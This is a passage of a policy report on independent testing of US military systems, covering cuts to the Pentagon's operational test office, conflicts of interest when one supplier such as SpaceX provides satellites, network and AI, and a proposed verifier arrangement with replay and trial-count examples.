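Hegseth cited duplication, delay and cost. The memo refers to an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" which slowed the delivery of weapons. In a statement quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), the Pentagon said the change would return the office to its statutory role and give the services "greater trust".

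The argument about duplication has some support from outside the administration. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told the magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He valued its work but thought it burdensome. The services have their own testers, and the office performed some tasks that the law does not require, such as spreading new test methods.

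William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, objected that the Air Force's test centre may lack the influence to get a fault fixed. Where the centre and the Pentagon's test office judge the same weapon, his objection is stronger than the complaint about duplication, because Congress created the office to give a second opinion from outside the service, and that involves some duplication.

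There is little evidence on how much the office delays programmes. It rejected only one of 88 test plans in fiscal 2025, so outright refusals can't have held up many programmes. That figure doesn't include the time programmes spend rewriting plans before approval, and Greg Zacharias, formerly the office's chief scientist, said plans must go through many versions. The Pentagon could support its case by publishing how many weeks approval takes and how many of those weeks the office accounts for.

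The promised saving of more than $300 million a year is large for an office with a budget of roughly $389 million. It can't come mainly from staff, because the 96 civilian posts would cost only about $29 million a year even at a generous $300,000 each. Most of the rest would have to come from contractors and projects the office funded. Hegseth's memo allowed the office to ask for contractors again after 60 days, and its staff regained access to the institute's data, so some of the saving may already have been lost.

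Nobody has published a full account, which would also subtract the cost of faults that testers find later or never find. The Coast Guard's unusable patrol boats cost far more than the Navy review that its Deepwater office had refused to fund, but that is one case, and most reviews do not prevent a loss of that size. In August 2026, Warren and the other members of Congress were still asking Hegseth who had calculated the $300 million.

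### A staffing law and the missing reports

Congress responded in section 904 of the defence authorization act for 2026. The secretary must now ensure that each year's budget request includes enough for the director to do the job. The section also provides for funding to hire federally funded research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139* has the amended text.

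The older law already required "sufficient professional staff" but didn't prevent the cuts. The new duty is easier to enforce because it applies to a specific budget figure, which Congress can compare with the workload and increase. But it still relies on the secretary's judgment of what is enough. Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. That report was overdue by May 2026. In June the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry.

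On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. POGO published copies and reported that the Pentagon had cited security. All the files were unclassified. They were still reachable on 17 August, which makes the security argument hard to believe.

The members of Congress argued that the removal defied the law, but the text is less clear. When the annual report is classified or restricted, the director must also send Congress an unrestricted version. The law doesn't mention a website, so the Pentagon could comply with the wording and still leave the public to get the report from Congress. But the change ended a practice that Congress and the Pentagon had long treated as normal.

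Congress uses the office's reports when it decides what to fund, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). They are also among the few official documents from which outsiders can regularly learn that a weapon has failed its tests. The 2025 report rated four of 11 systems (36%) fully effective in operation, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to establish a decline, but without the report people outside the government would lack the data to ask whether there was one.

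### How a fast purchase can miss the test

The bar on full production applies to major defence acquisition programmes, certain large parts of them, and elements of the ballistic missile defence system. Since 2016 the Pentagon has increasingly used a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, to develop prototypes and field equipment. Programmes on this route fall outside the office's formal mandate. The director can still choose to oversee them, and Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. As of February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes.

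Staff told GAO that the services could use the faster route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The audit does not show that a service chose the route for that reason, and a service might just want the equipment sooner. Whatever the motive, the effect on testing is much the same if the office has too few people to take on the programmes that the law leaves to its discretion.

Using an other transaction agreement does not by itself cancel a required test, because the testing rules depend on the kind of programme rather than the kind of contract. But a prototype may never reach the decision at which the law requires a test result. For example, the Space Force might order 40 satellites as a prototype constellation, and commanders might start using the data as soon as the satellites work. The Space Force may then never decide separately to begin full production, because it has already bought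 the constellation.

Software fits the rule even less well, because a developer can copy a language model to every command post in an afternoon, without a first batch or a factory line. As a partial remedy, the law requires the director to send a report as soon as possible if the Pentagon decides to use a major system before the production decision. An early report may contain very little, however. In ten of its 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, the office could not fully judge performance because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data.

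GAO had found a related weakness in December 2025. The Pentagon's policies for both the ordinary and the middle-tier routes largely failed to bring testers in early, although early involvement is one way to test quickly without testing less. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of the 13, according to the letter to Hegseth.

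### Golden Dome and the reason for the cuts

Golden Dome is President Trump's planned network of sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in space to defend the United States against missile attacks. The Pentagon expects it to cost about $180 billion. At the end of April 2025, the operational test office told other Pentagon offices that it had put Golden Dome on its oversight list. Hegseth's order came about four weeks later.

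Bertrand's CNN report, *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, cites multiple officials for the sequence of events. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, goes further, citing anonymous sources who said the decision to oversee Golden Dome was the final provocation after years of friction between the office and the services. One of them described "a perfect storm". Hegseth's memo does not mention Golden Dome, and it cites an internal study that may have begun before April. The timing and the sources make the claim credible as a partial explanation, but nobody has produced a document that confirms it.

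Two Democratic lawmakers wrote to the Pentagon that autumn about the programmes it had dropped from oversight. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) reports that these included space and missile-defence efforts that "could enable the Golden Dome architecture". According to the Office of Senator Warren's *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing*, the Pentagon told Warren on 5 August that the list had 251 programmes, and two days later the test office published a list without 94 of them. The new list was dated 31 July.

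A Republican-controlled Senate panel wanted the office to oversee an assessment of Golden Dome, Capaccio (2025) reported for Bloomberg, but the House version of the spending bill had no such provision. The public record leaves it unclear whether Golden Dome itself is still on the oversight list. The office has strong legal grounds for overseeing it. The production rule names elements of the ballistic missile defence system. The director also has a right to the results of every test by the Missile Defense Agency, which develops such systems, and can send observers. That agency is Golden Dome's "integration, and test lead", according to Lieutenant General Collins's *Written statement* to Congress in 2026.

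Hegseth announced in June 2026 that the first Golden Dome test had been a total success and that the system had autonomously found and destroyed several threats with directed-energy weapons, according to *EUA anunciam primeiro teste bem-sucedido do sistema de defesa*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper O Popular. In August Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, described two tests, one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. He said they "were designed to validate software" and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

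The Golden Dome office seems to have hosted both tests, since Gibson spoke of further tests it plans to host. People from the military and industry watched. Gibson was pleased that companies could attend, including some outside established programmes, and called this unusual in military testing. DefenseScoop's account does not mention the operational test office, so it offers no evidence of independent evaluation.

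Early tests are normally held this way, and Gibson said the programme wants to learn where the system fails. But the programme, which needs funding for the next year, also decided what to announce. Its public result, "total success", leaves out how many targets the system faced, how many it missed, and whether it ever selected something harmless.

### The SpaceX satellites

The office could oversee SpaceX's aircraft-tracking satellites and data network, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it does. In July 2026, the public oversight list on the office's *Publications* page was dated 14 May, about two weeks before SpaceX received the two orders. Only people with a Pentagon identity card could open the version that the office updates weekly.

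Albon puts the thresholds for mandatory oversight at $525 million for research and development, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion for procurement. SpaceX's two agreements are each worth more than $2 billion, so either would normally qualify if the Pentagon counts the money as development. If the Space Force manages them on a rapid route, though, they would come under oversight only if the director chose to add them, whatever their size.

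Oversight would also give the director different evidence for each part of the chain. The data network's logs should count as Pentagon records, because the government will run the network. The tracking satellites' raw data would be available on the same terms only if the Space Force receives and keeps it. To find out why Grok gave a particular answer in Maven, the director might need records from SpaceX and Palantir as well as the Pentagon's own.

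## Rules that bar builders from judging their own work

The law that bars a contractor's employees from running the operational test of their own weapon applies an old principle, that builders should not judge their own work, to one kind of test. Computer scientists, accounting regulators and procurement lawyers have based broader rules on the same principle, with different exceptions and enforcers.

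### Certifying a procedure and running it

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, compared military and commercial computer security. The armed forces mainly wanted to keep secrets from leaking, while businesses worried more about fraud and error and so needed to control who could change a record and how. Under the two main rules of Clark and Wilson's model, staff may change important records only through approved programs, and anyone who can certify such a program as correct may not run it, at least on live data.

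Suppose a buyer at an office enters an order for ten radar parts at $500 each. A warehouse clerk records that eight have arrived, but the supplier sends a $5,000 invoice for all ten. The payment program compares the three records and proposes to pay $4,000 for the eight that arrived, and a manager approves. The computer keeps a list of who may run which program on which records, so the buyer can't record a delivery and the clerk can't approve a payment. It also adds every step to a log that nobody can edit.

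The engineer who certified the payment program is not on that list. Otherwise, the engineer could certify a version that skips the comparison, then use it to pay a friend for parts that never arrived. With the rule in place, this fraud would take at least two people.

A target record can work the same way. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, and an analyst nominates it for a strike. The nomination program accepts the nomination only if it has an image from the past 90 days, a second analyst's confirmation and no unanswered warning about old intelligence. An officer who is short of targets cannot extend the 90-day limit, and the engineer who can extend it cannot nominate targets. Commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings before the strike on Minab. Under the model, they could bypass them only through another certified program, which would log their names.

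Payments are easier to check, however. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* points out that a company can compare its records with physical things by counting its stock or money. The army can't send someone to look inside the barracks, so it has to rely on images. If one company supplies both the images and the database, the check compares that company's records with its own images.

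The computer enforces the list, but people do the certifying, and the computer cannot check how well they do it. Clark and Wilson also accepted that separation fails when employees collude. Their model is not law, but it quickly influenced security specialists. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting they held in October 1987 in response to the paper. The federal security control on separation of duties rests on the same principle.

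Much of the evidence for the principle comes from organisations that ignored it. At the British bank Barings, Nick Leeson ran both a trading desk in Singapore and the office that settled its trades. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended splitting the two jobs, but Leeson kept both. He hid losses that reached about £827 million and ruined the bank in 1995. Such cases show how bad the damage can be, but not how often separation prevents fraud, because prevented frauds leave few traces.

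### Auditors who also build the accounts

Auditors are outside accountants who check a company's accounts on behalf of its shareholders. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting and tax services.

The Powers report of 2002, commissioned by Enron's board, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two sets of partnerships that Enron used to make its accounts look better. This smaller sum is better evidence of a conflict, because Andersen's auditors then had to judge accounting that their own firm had helped to design.

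Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, had tried to bar this combination before Enron collapsed in December 2001. In November 2000 the SEC settled for a compromise that let auditors go on selling many such services but made their clients disclose the fees, which is how the public learned what Enron had paid. Cray's *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?* says the proposal failed because members of Congress threatened the SEC's funding, though its claim that the proposal "went nowhere" is slightly too strong.

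After Enron went bankrupt, House and Senate committees opened a series of investigations, which the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* describes. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars a firm that audits a listed company from designing or installing that company's financial information systems, keeping its books, valuing its assets or doing its internal audits.

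The exceptions are fairly narrow. The SEC allows an auditor to build a system if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit won't examine the system's results. An auditor can generally give tax advice if the company's audit committee, a group of its directors, approves it beforehand. An accounting firm can also sell systems to any company that it doesn't audit. The audited company still pays the auditor, although the audit committee now does the hiring instead of the managers.

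The SEC enforces the ban together with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a regulator the Act created to inspect audit firms' files. In 2019 the accounting firm PwC paid more than $7.9 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC said PwC had exercised decision-making authority in the design and installation of software for an audit client's financial reporting.

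Researchers disagree about whether audits got worse when auditors also sold their clients other services. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more of these services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat profit forecasts and made larger adjustments to the accounting estimates that managers control. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) took better account of companies' performance and found that most of this pattern disappeared. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial trouble and found no sign that auditors with larger non-audit fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail.

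The most relevant null result is from Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), who tested whether companies that later had to correct their accounts had bought more services from their auditors. They found no significant link with fees for designing financial information systems, the service that Congress banned. They found a link with a miscellaneous category of other services, while companies that bought tax services had fewer corrections. The legal scholar Roberta Romano (2005) surveyed 25 studies and concluded that 19 gave no support for the ban.

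These studies mostly used data from before the ban and could count only errors that somebody later discovered. They may have missed faults that auditors built into systems and then overlooked. Still, a large effect should have been visible, so the ban alone probably did not improve audits much.

The evidence for inspections is better. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which had auditors in countries that did not let the American regulator inspect them. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about failing clients and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls than the others did. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began.

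For targeting systems, this suggests that a right to inspect records may do more than a ban on selling two services. But Andersen was a separate company from Enron and had access to Enron's books. A supplier that judged its own satellites would have a much stronger conflict of interest, closer to a company auditing itself.

### Conflicts of interest in government contracts

The US government's general purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), cover organizational conflicts of interest. These are cases where a contractor's other work or interests could bias its judgment or give it an unfair advantage. Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* lists three kinds:

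- **Unequal access to information:** a contractor learns something non-public in one job, such as a rival's prices, that helps it win another.
- **Biased ground rules:** a contractor helps to write the specification for a purchase and then competes for it.
- **Impaired objectivity:** a contractor has to assess its own products, or those of a related company or a rival.

When the Department of Defense (DoD) proposed its own conflict-of-interest rules in 2010, it traced these categories to *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a 1995 decision by GAO. GAO audits for Congress and also hears complaints from losing bidders. In that case, a consultant that helped the government judge bids for military health insurance belonged to the same corporate group as one bidder's subcontractor.

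Crowell's *FAR Part 9 Crosswalk* lists the headings of the general rules, which cover systems engineering, specifications, evaluation services and access to proprietary information. A firm that gives the government technical direction on a system it is not responsible for building may not then supply that system or its main components. A firm may not evaluate its own offers without safeguards to protect the government.

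The FAR has an exception that would help SpaceX. It treats the advantage of a company that develops a new system as unavoidable, so the developer may help specify the system and then build it. An agency head, or a senior official with delegated authority, can also waive any of the rules in writing if a waiver is in the government's interest.

The contracting officer has to look for conflicts before awarding a contract. If the officer misses one, the main outside check is a complaint from a losing bidder. That check works badly when a conflict arises after the award. xAI won its Pentagon contract before it merged with SpaceX, and there was no new competition in which a rival could have objected.

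Congress added a special rule for major weapons in 2009, and the Pentagon implemented it at the end of 2010. A company that provides systems engineering and technical assistance on a major weapons programme generally may not also be a main contractor or major subcontractor on it. The Pentagon must also get advice on a system's architecture from sources independent of the builder. When a prime contractor gives a major subsystem to another part of its own group, contracting officers must consider the risk of a conflict of interest, but they can still let the award go ahead.

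### The unfinished reform of 2025 and 2026

In December 2022 Congress told the council that writes the FAR to update its conflict-of-interest rules. The law followed an outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time, according to *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* (Prince, Ramish and colleagues, 2025). The law called for clearer definitions and examples but set no new standards of its own (Inside Government Contracts, *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs*, 2025).

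The council published a proposal in January 2025, having withdrawn an earlier one in 2021 because it was ten years old (Federal Register, 2025). The new proposal would move the conflict rules from Part 9 of the FAR, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, on business conduct. It also drew on the withdrawn draft, which would have let an agency accept a risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver. Skipping the waiver would save time, but a waiver creates a signed record of who accepted the risk, which would help anyone investigating a failure.

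The council also proposed adding to the FAR a principle from past cases, that officials need hard facts to disqualify a bidder. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* quotes the council as saying that "innuendo and supposition" would not be enough. This standard is fair to bidders, and an official can establish from contracts alone that a company would be judging its own product. Proving that a supplier has concealed a fault is much harder if the supplier holds all the logs.

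Meanwhile, the Trump administration began rewriting the whole FAR. The new Part 3, released in September 2025, left out the conflict proposal, which the FAR Council said it would handle separately, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* (2025). The new Part 9 dropped its sections on contractor teams and defence production pools, but GSA, which buys for much of the government, does not list the conflict rules among the main removals. In July 2026 four senators from both parties complained that the conflict rules were two years late (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

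A formal version of Part 9 followed on 18 September 2026. Some of the council's recent proposals have absorbed other pending reforms, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), so the conflict rules may change in the same way. Agencies have already signed contracts on interim terms, as Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* (2026) explains, so anyone investigating a conflict must first establish which version applies.

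### Applying the rules to one supplier

SpaceX's position could produce all three kinds of procurement conflict. If its engineers can see traffic on the Backbone network, they might learn how well Rocket Lab's or STR's aircraft-tracking satellites perform before the next competition. If SpaceX helps set the maximum age of a position report, it might propose a limit that its own satellites meet easily. And if Pentagon staff use Grok for market research on satellites, a SpaceX product would help assess SpaceX and its rivals. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, and encryption or contract terms may already prevent the first conflict.

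| Rule | Bars one firm from supplying every layer? | Bars the firm from evaluating itself? | Binds other transaction agreements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Wilson's model | No | No; two employees of one firm can satisfy it | Only if the buyer adopts it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley's ban, if Congress copied it for weapons testers | No | Yes | Only if Congress said so |
| FAR conflict rules | No | Mostly, when the government hires the firm as an evaluator | No |
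| Special rule for major weapons | No | It bars most technical advisers from building the system | No |
| Ban on contractors running operational tests | No | Yes, for operational tests of covered programmes | Yes, if the programme is covered |

None of these rules stops a company from supplying every layer, because they limit the roles a company can combine, and supplying three products is a single role. Even the limits on lead integrators would probably not apply to a company that builds most of what it sells. The rules also do not cover a manufacturer's own test results. Bollinger's certificate for the patrol boats' hulls would probably not have counted as a conflict of interest, since the government had not hired the shipyard as an evaluator.

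The contract form creates a larger gap. Both of SpaceX's satellite deals are other transaction agreements, so the FAR's conflict rules do not apply unless the Space Force writes in similar terms. GAO generally hears complaints only about whether the agency was entitled to use such an agreement, not about who won it, so rivals also lose their usual way to enforce such rules.

Security rules are harder to avoid because they apply to government systems under any type of agreement. The Army's NGC2 prototype was also developed under an other transaction agreement, and Chiulli could still refuse it permission to operate. The federal control on separation of duties therefore covers a targeting network too, but one company's staff can fill both of the roles it separates.

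### Firewalls, recusal and outside reviewers

A firewall, one of three remedies contractors usually offer for a conflict of interest, separates two groups of employees so that neither can see the other's files. GAO accepts firewalls for unequal access to information but considers them almost irrelevant to impaired objectivity, because both groups still work for a company that profits from a good result. In a targeting chain, a firewall could protect Rocket Lab's data from SpaceX's bid writers, but it could not make SpaceX's evaluation of its own tracks independent.

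Separate teams might still make fewer of the same mistakes. In the earlier calculation for two checks, cutting the shared portion of their misses from 30% to 10% roughly halved the errors that passed both. A firewall might achieve some of that reduction if the teams also used different tools and data. But it could stop engineers from tracing a late position report by comparing satellite and software logs.

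Under recusal, a person or company with a conflict of interest steps aside from a particular decision. This works well for a consultancy that evaluates 20 products and makes one of them, because someone else can evaluate that one. A company that supplies every layer would have to step aside from nearly every evaluation. Recusing individual managers would help little at SpaceX, where Musk controls the shareholder votes.

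Outside reviewers are the best remedy for impaired objectivity, but the contractor under review often proposes to hire them. The reviewers then depend on the contractor for money and instructions, as checkers under a prime integrator do. Even a fully independent reviewer may not see the evidence. The American Bureau of Shipping, for example, never saw Bollinger's hull calculation.

The government can avoid both problems by choosing and paying the reviewer and giving the reviewer a contractual right to the raw data and logs. The Space Force can negotiate such a right under other transaction agreements, and could do so in its next award for aircraft-tracking satellites.

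## An oversight arrangement for a single-supplier chain

A right to see raw data and logs is useful only if someone independent uses it and can act on what they find. This arrangement therefore has seven parts: a verifier outside the programme, government copies of the data at each layer boundary, ground truth from other sensors, hidden test sets, retests after updates, a power to halt use, and reports to Congress. Most of these already exist in American practice or in a published proposal. The copying at every boundary, the division of roles and the reduced version for urgent use are this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tried the whole combination.

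### The seven parts

The verifier would be a permanent body with its own line in the budget, like NASA's software checkers, and would choose what to test without the programme's approval. The Pentagon's operational test office is the obvious place to put it, because the office's director already reports directly to Congress. The office could hire a nonprofit research centre to do the technical work, provided the office itself pays and directs the centre.

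Government recorders would copy the data wherever it passes from one layer to the next and stamp each copy with the time from a government clock. Radar satellites collect far more raw data than is practical to send to the ground, so each would send a random sample directly to a government ground station, bypassing the network under test. It would keep the rest for as long as its storage allows, in case the verifier asks for it. For every raw file, the satellite would also send down a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the supplier later handed over an altered file, its hash would not match. But the hash could not show that the satellite had measured correctly.

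The Pentagon has chosen Viasat to build the operations centre for SpaceX's network under a contract worth up to $450 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Taps Viasat for $450 Million Golden Dome Data Relay Operations Center* (2026). If that contract requires Viasat to copy every configuration change to government storage, SpaceX will not be the only holder of the history that Ukraine lacked. But SatNews' *Space Force Grants SpaceX Architectural Design Authority* (2026) reports that the Space Force has also given SpaceX authority over the network's design. That probably gives the company a large say in where recorders can go, so the Space Force should choose the recording points itself.

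Ground truth would come from sensors the supplier does not own, such as ground radars, test flights that record their own positions, and other companies' satellites. Rival companies gain if SpaceX looks bad, so the verifier would collect tracks from both SpaceX and its rivals and would not show either side the other's data.

The Pentagon already has a good rule on hidden tests. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers of AI to keep an independent set of test cases that has nothing in common with the training data and that the developer never sees. Testers should also use contracts to get access to the developer's training data, trained models and computing environment. But the manual excludes generative AI, so it does not cover Grok's work in Maven.

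MYSTIC DEPOT, a project that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies opened to bidders in March 2026, could fill part of that gap. They want software that can run the same tests on any company's AI, including on classified computers, and simulate a failing network. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reports that they also want government benchmarks with "gaming resistance", so that companies cannot train for the test. This would be a good tool for the verifier, but because it would test the model, it could not reveal an aircraft that the satellites had missed.

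A civilian version is further along but less suitable. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, NIST (2026) acts as a neutral third party, running companies' models on data the companies never receive. The programme is voluntary, began with three tests and results from one model, and cannot yet handle even controlled unclassified data.

Under the 2024 manual, programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Under the arrangement, every update to the satellites and the network would also trigger new tests, because those updates change the data the model receives.

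If the verifier found a serious fault, it could halt one function, such as automatic labels on aircraft tracks, and leave the rest running. Operators would go back to an earlier version or identify aircraft by hand. The manual already calls for testers to support both kinds of fallback, but it doesn't let them order either.

The verifier would report to the defence secretary and Congress at the same time, as the test office's director does now. Each report would list halts, decisions to lift them, and requests for data that the supplier had refused or answered late. Congress would also need to require an unclassified version to be posted online, since the test office was able to take down 25 years of reports.

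Much of this arrangement has to be written into law. Hegseth's January memo on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. The board could presumably waive requirements that appear only in a manual, or the requirement to use a verifier that exists only because an official set it up.

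### Who may hold which role

| Role | Who may hold it | Roles the holder may never also have |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The supplier | Test, approve, investigate |
| Operate | The command that uses the chain, with help from the supplier's staff | Approve, investigate |
| Test | The verifier | Build, approve |
| Approve | An authorizing official outside the programme and the command that uses the chain | Build, operate, test, investigate |
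| Investigate | The inspector general, or people whom the inspector general appoints | Build, operate, approve |

The arrangement bars the verifier from also approving the system, because the verifier has to retest it for years and an official who has approved a system has a reason to defend it. Combining the roles does have an advantage, since Gabriele Chiulli's review of the Army's NGC2 network worked partly because the same official could refuse permission. The verifier would keep that leverage through the power to stop a function, which only the authorizing official could restart, with written reasons.

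Three pairs of roles can overlap under certain conditions. The supplier's engineers may help run the network if the government records what they change. Soldiers must take part in operational tests, but they should not score the results. The verifier can investigate ordinary faults, but if people have died, the inspector general should lead, because investigators may have to ask why the verifier missed the fault.

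Under these rules, the Pentagon's AI office could not both develop Maven's algorithms and approve them. The rules also apply to whole companies, unlike the federal control on separation of duties, so moving a tester to a different SpaceX department would not satisfy them.

### Replaying a false track

Suppose an airliner is crossing a strait at 250 metres per second. At 03:17:40 an operator's display shows a second aircraft 10 kilometres behind it, with no identity broadcast and the label "military aircraft, 91%". A coastal radar and another company's satellites both show only the airliner. The second aircraft does not exist, and the verifier has to find out which layer produced the false track.

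The verifier takes the copy from each boundary, runs it through the next piece of software on its own computers, and compares the result with what the live system produced.

| Step | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Run the recorded track through a stored copy of the labelling model | The same label, at 91% | The model gave its usual answer to the track it received |
| Run the reports that left the network through the tracking software | The same two tracks | The false track was already implicit in the reports |
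| Compare reports entering the network with reports leaving it | Three came out 40 seconds late, with their measurement times replaced by arrival times | The network changed the data |
| Process the satellite's raw data for those reports with the verifier's own software | One aircraft, where and when the satellite reported it | The satellite was right |
| Put the original times back and rerun the tracking software | One track | The changed times were enough to create the second aircraft |

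The tracking software had received positions that were 40 seconds old but looked new. An airliner cannot be in two places at once, so the software started a second track. That track did not match the airliner's broadcast identity, so the model treated it as a silent aircraft following a civilian one.

The replay also suggests a second repair. The tracking software could have rejected the three late reports by checking their serial numbers, which were lower than those of reports that had already arrived. The verifier can then search its stored logs for every other report with a changed time and count how many tracks the fault affected that month.

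Without the copied logs, the verifier could still show that the second aircraft was false, but not why. If it had only the reports that left the network, it would probably conclude, wrongly, that the satellite had detected something that wasn't there, because the reports would look recent and the tracking software would handle them correctly. SpaceX could make the full comparison itself and publish an honest answer, but nobody outside the company could tell whether that answer was correct.

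Complete copies would show that the network changed the times, but not whether the cause was an update, a setting or an instruction. The verifier would need the configuration history to determine that. If a language model had written the label, a single replay might not reproduce it, because such models can answer the same question differently each time. The verifier would have to run the exact prompt through the same version perhaps 100 times and count how often the label came back. A replay also can't recover an aircraft that the satellite never recorded.

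### How many trials, and who picks them

Before service, the verifier needs to know how often the software mislabels aircraft. Suppose the requirement is an error rate below 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The verifier wants enough trials that software with a 1% error rate would get through without a mistake less than 5% of the time:

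$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So 299 trials without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

Good software can often fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% comfortably meets the requirement, but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about one time in four. A longer test can allow a few errors at the same confidence, such as one in 473 trials or two in 628. The verifier should fix the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials after each error until the result looks good lowers the confidence below 95%.

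The trials also have to be independent. If the software tends to get a whole flight right or wrong, 300 position reports from ten flights count as fewer than 300 trials. In the extreme case they count as ten, and ten trials without an error show only that the error rate is below 26%.

This arithmetic does not work if the supplier chose the trials. Suppose a library holds 10,000 recorded tracks, of which 9,000 are clean and 1,000 have gaps. The software gets 0.1% of the clean tracks and 20% of the tracks with gaps wrong, so its overall error rate is about 2.1%. If the verifier draws 299 tracks at random, the software has a 0.2% chance of making no errors. If the supplier picks 299 clean tracks, the chance is 74%. A report could describe either result as "299 trials, no errors". The formula gives a correct error rate only for the collection the trials came from, and the supplier's collection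 leaves out the tracks with gaps, where the software fails most often.

A supplier could also pass by trying repeatedly. Software with a 1% error rate passes about 5% of the time, so it has a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts with new cases. The verifier therefore has to report every attempt. It also has to replace the hidden cases regularly, because a supplier can learn something about them even from a list of passes and failures.

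The verifier can make a similar mistake. Ground truth is easiest to get for aircraft that broadcast their identity and file flight plans, and those are probably also the easiest for the software to label. If so, a random sample of tracks with known answers would overstate the software's accuracy, as the supplier's choice did. Test flights with the identity broadcast switched off are expensive, but they are the best way to correct for this.

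### Data rights in the contract

The verifier needs the right to receive raw samples, logs and model versions, to run them on its own computers, and to share them with its contractors. The Pentagon has a poor record of securing such rights. In September 2025 GAO reported that, among the programmes it examined, none of the finished intellectual property strategies included everything Pentagon policy required. Some programmes had come to depend on one supplier because they lacked data rights. The Pentagon agreed to improve its planning, but in September 2026 it expected one of the fixes to take another year, according to GAO. The Space Force may well award more contracts for aircraft-tracking satellites before then.

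A short list of required data with a practical test would work better than asking for everything. The programmes in GAO's report received thousands of separate data products and struggled to check whether they were complete. To test a delivery, the verifier could replay one recorded hour of operations, and the supplier would get its next payment only if the replay reproduced what operators had seen. A missing file or an undocumented format would show up that day instead of after an accident.

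Two proposals by Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) would help. The first is that every military AI model should come with a bill of materials, a file listing its components, training data, security tests and the government's rights to each part. The second is a standard contract clause that would let any military service use, modify, test and redeploy a model. Many AI contracts accept ordinary commercial licences, which can limit a product to one programme or group of users, so a verifier outside the programme might have no right to run the model.

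*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper on AI in government, recommends audit rights, terms that make it easier to change suppliers, and data access for courts and Congress as well as agencies. Court access might have helped in the Mississippi case, where the government asked a judge to rely on a declaration about Grok that nobody had cross-examined.

### Other remedies and the faults they catch

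Several common remedies for dependence on one supplier also help with checking, but each covers only part of the chain.

| Remedy | Faults it can expose | Faults it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier of tracking satellites | Missed or false detections by one company's satellites | Faults in a network or program that handles both feeds |
| A second network | Reports that one network loses, delays or changes | Wrong detections and wrong labels |
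| Government ownership of the data layer | Loss or alteration of data between layers | Missed aircraft, wrong labels, and the government's own mistakes |
| Open interfaces | Faults that testers provoke with their own inputs | Faults that nobody thinks to provoke, and the internal causes of the rest |
| Replaceable models | Errors that one model makes and another does not | Errors in the data that both models read, and mistakes they share |

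Each remedy would have affected the false-track case differently. A second constellation would have exposed the error at once by showing only one aircraft, but it would not have located the fault. If the government had owned the data layer and kept the reports from both ends of the network, its staff could have found the changed times. With open interfaces, a tester might have fed late reports into the tracking software a year earlier and found the problem before anyone relied on the software. Replacing the model would not have helped, because the new model would have received the same false track.

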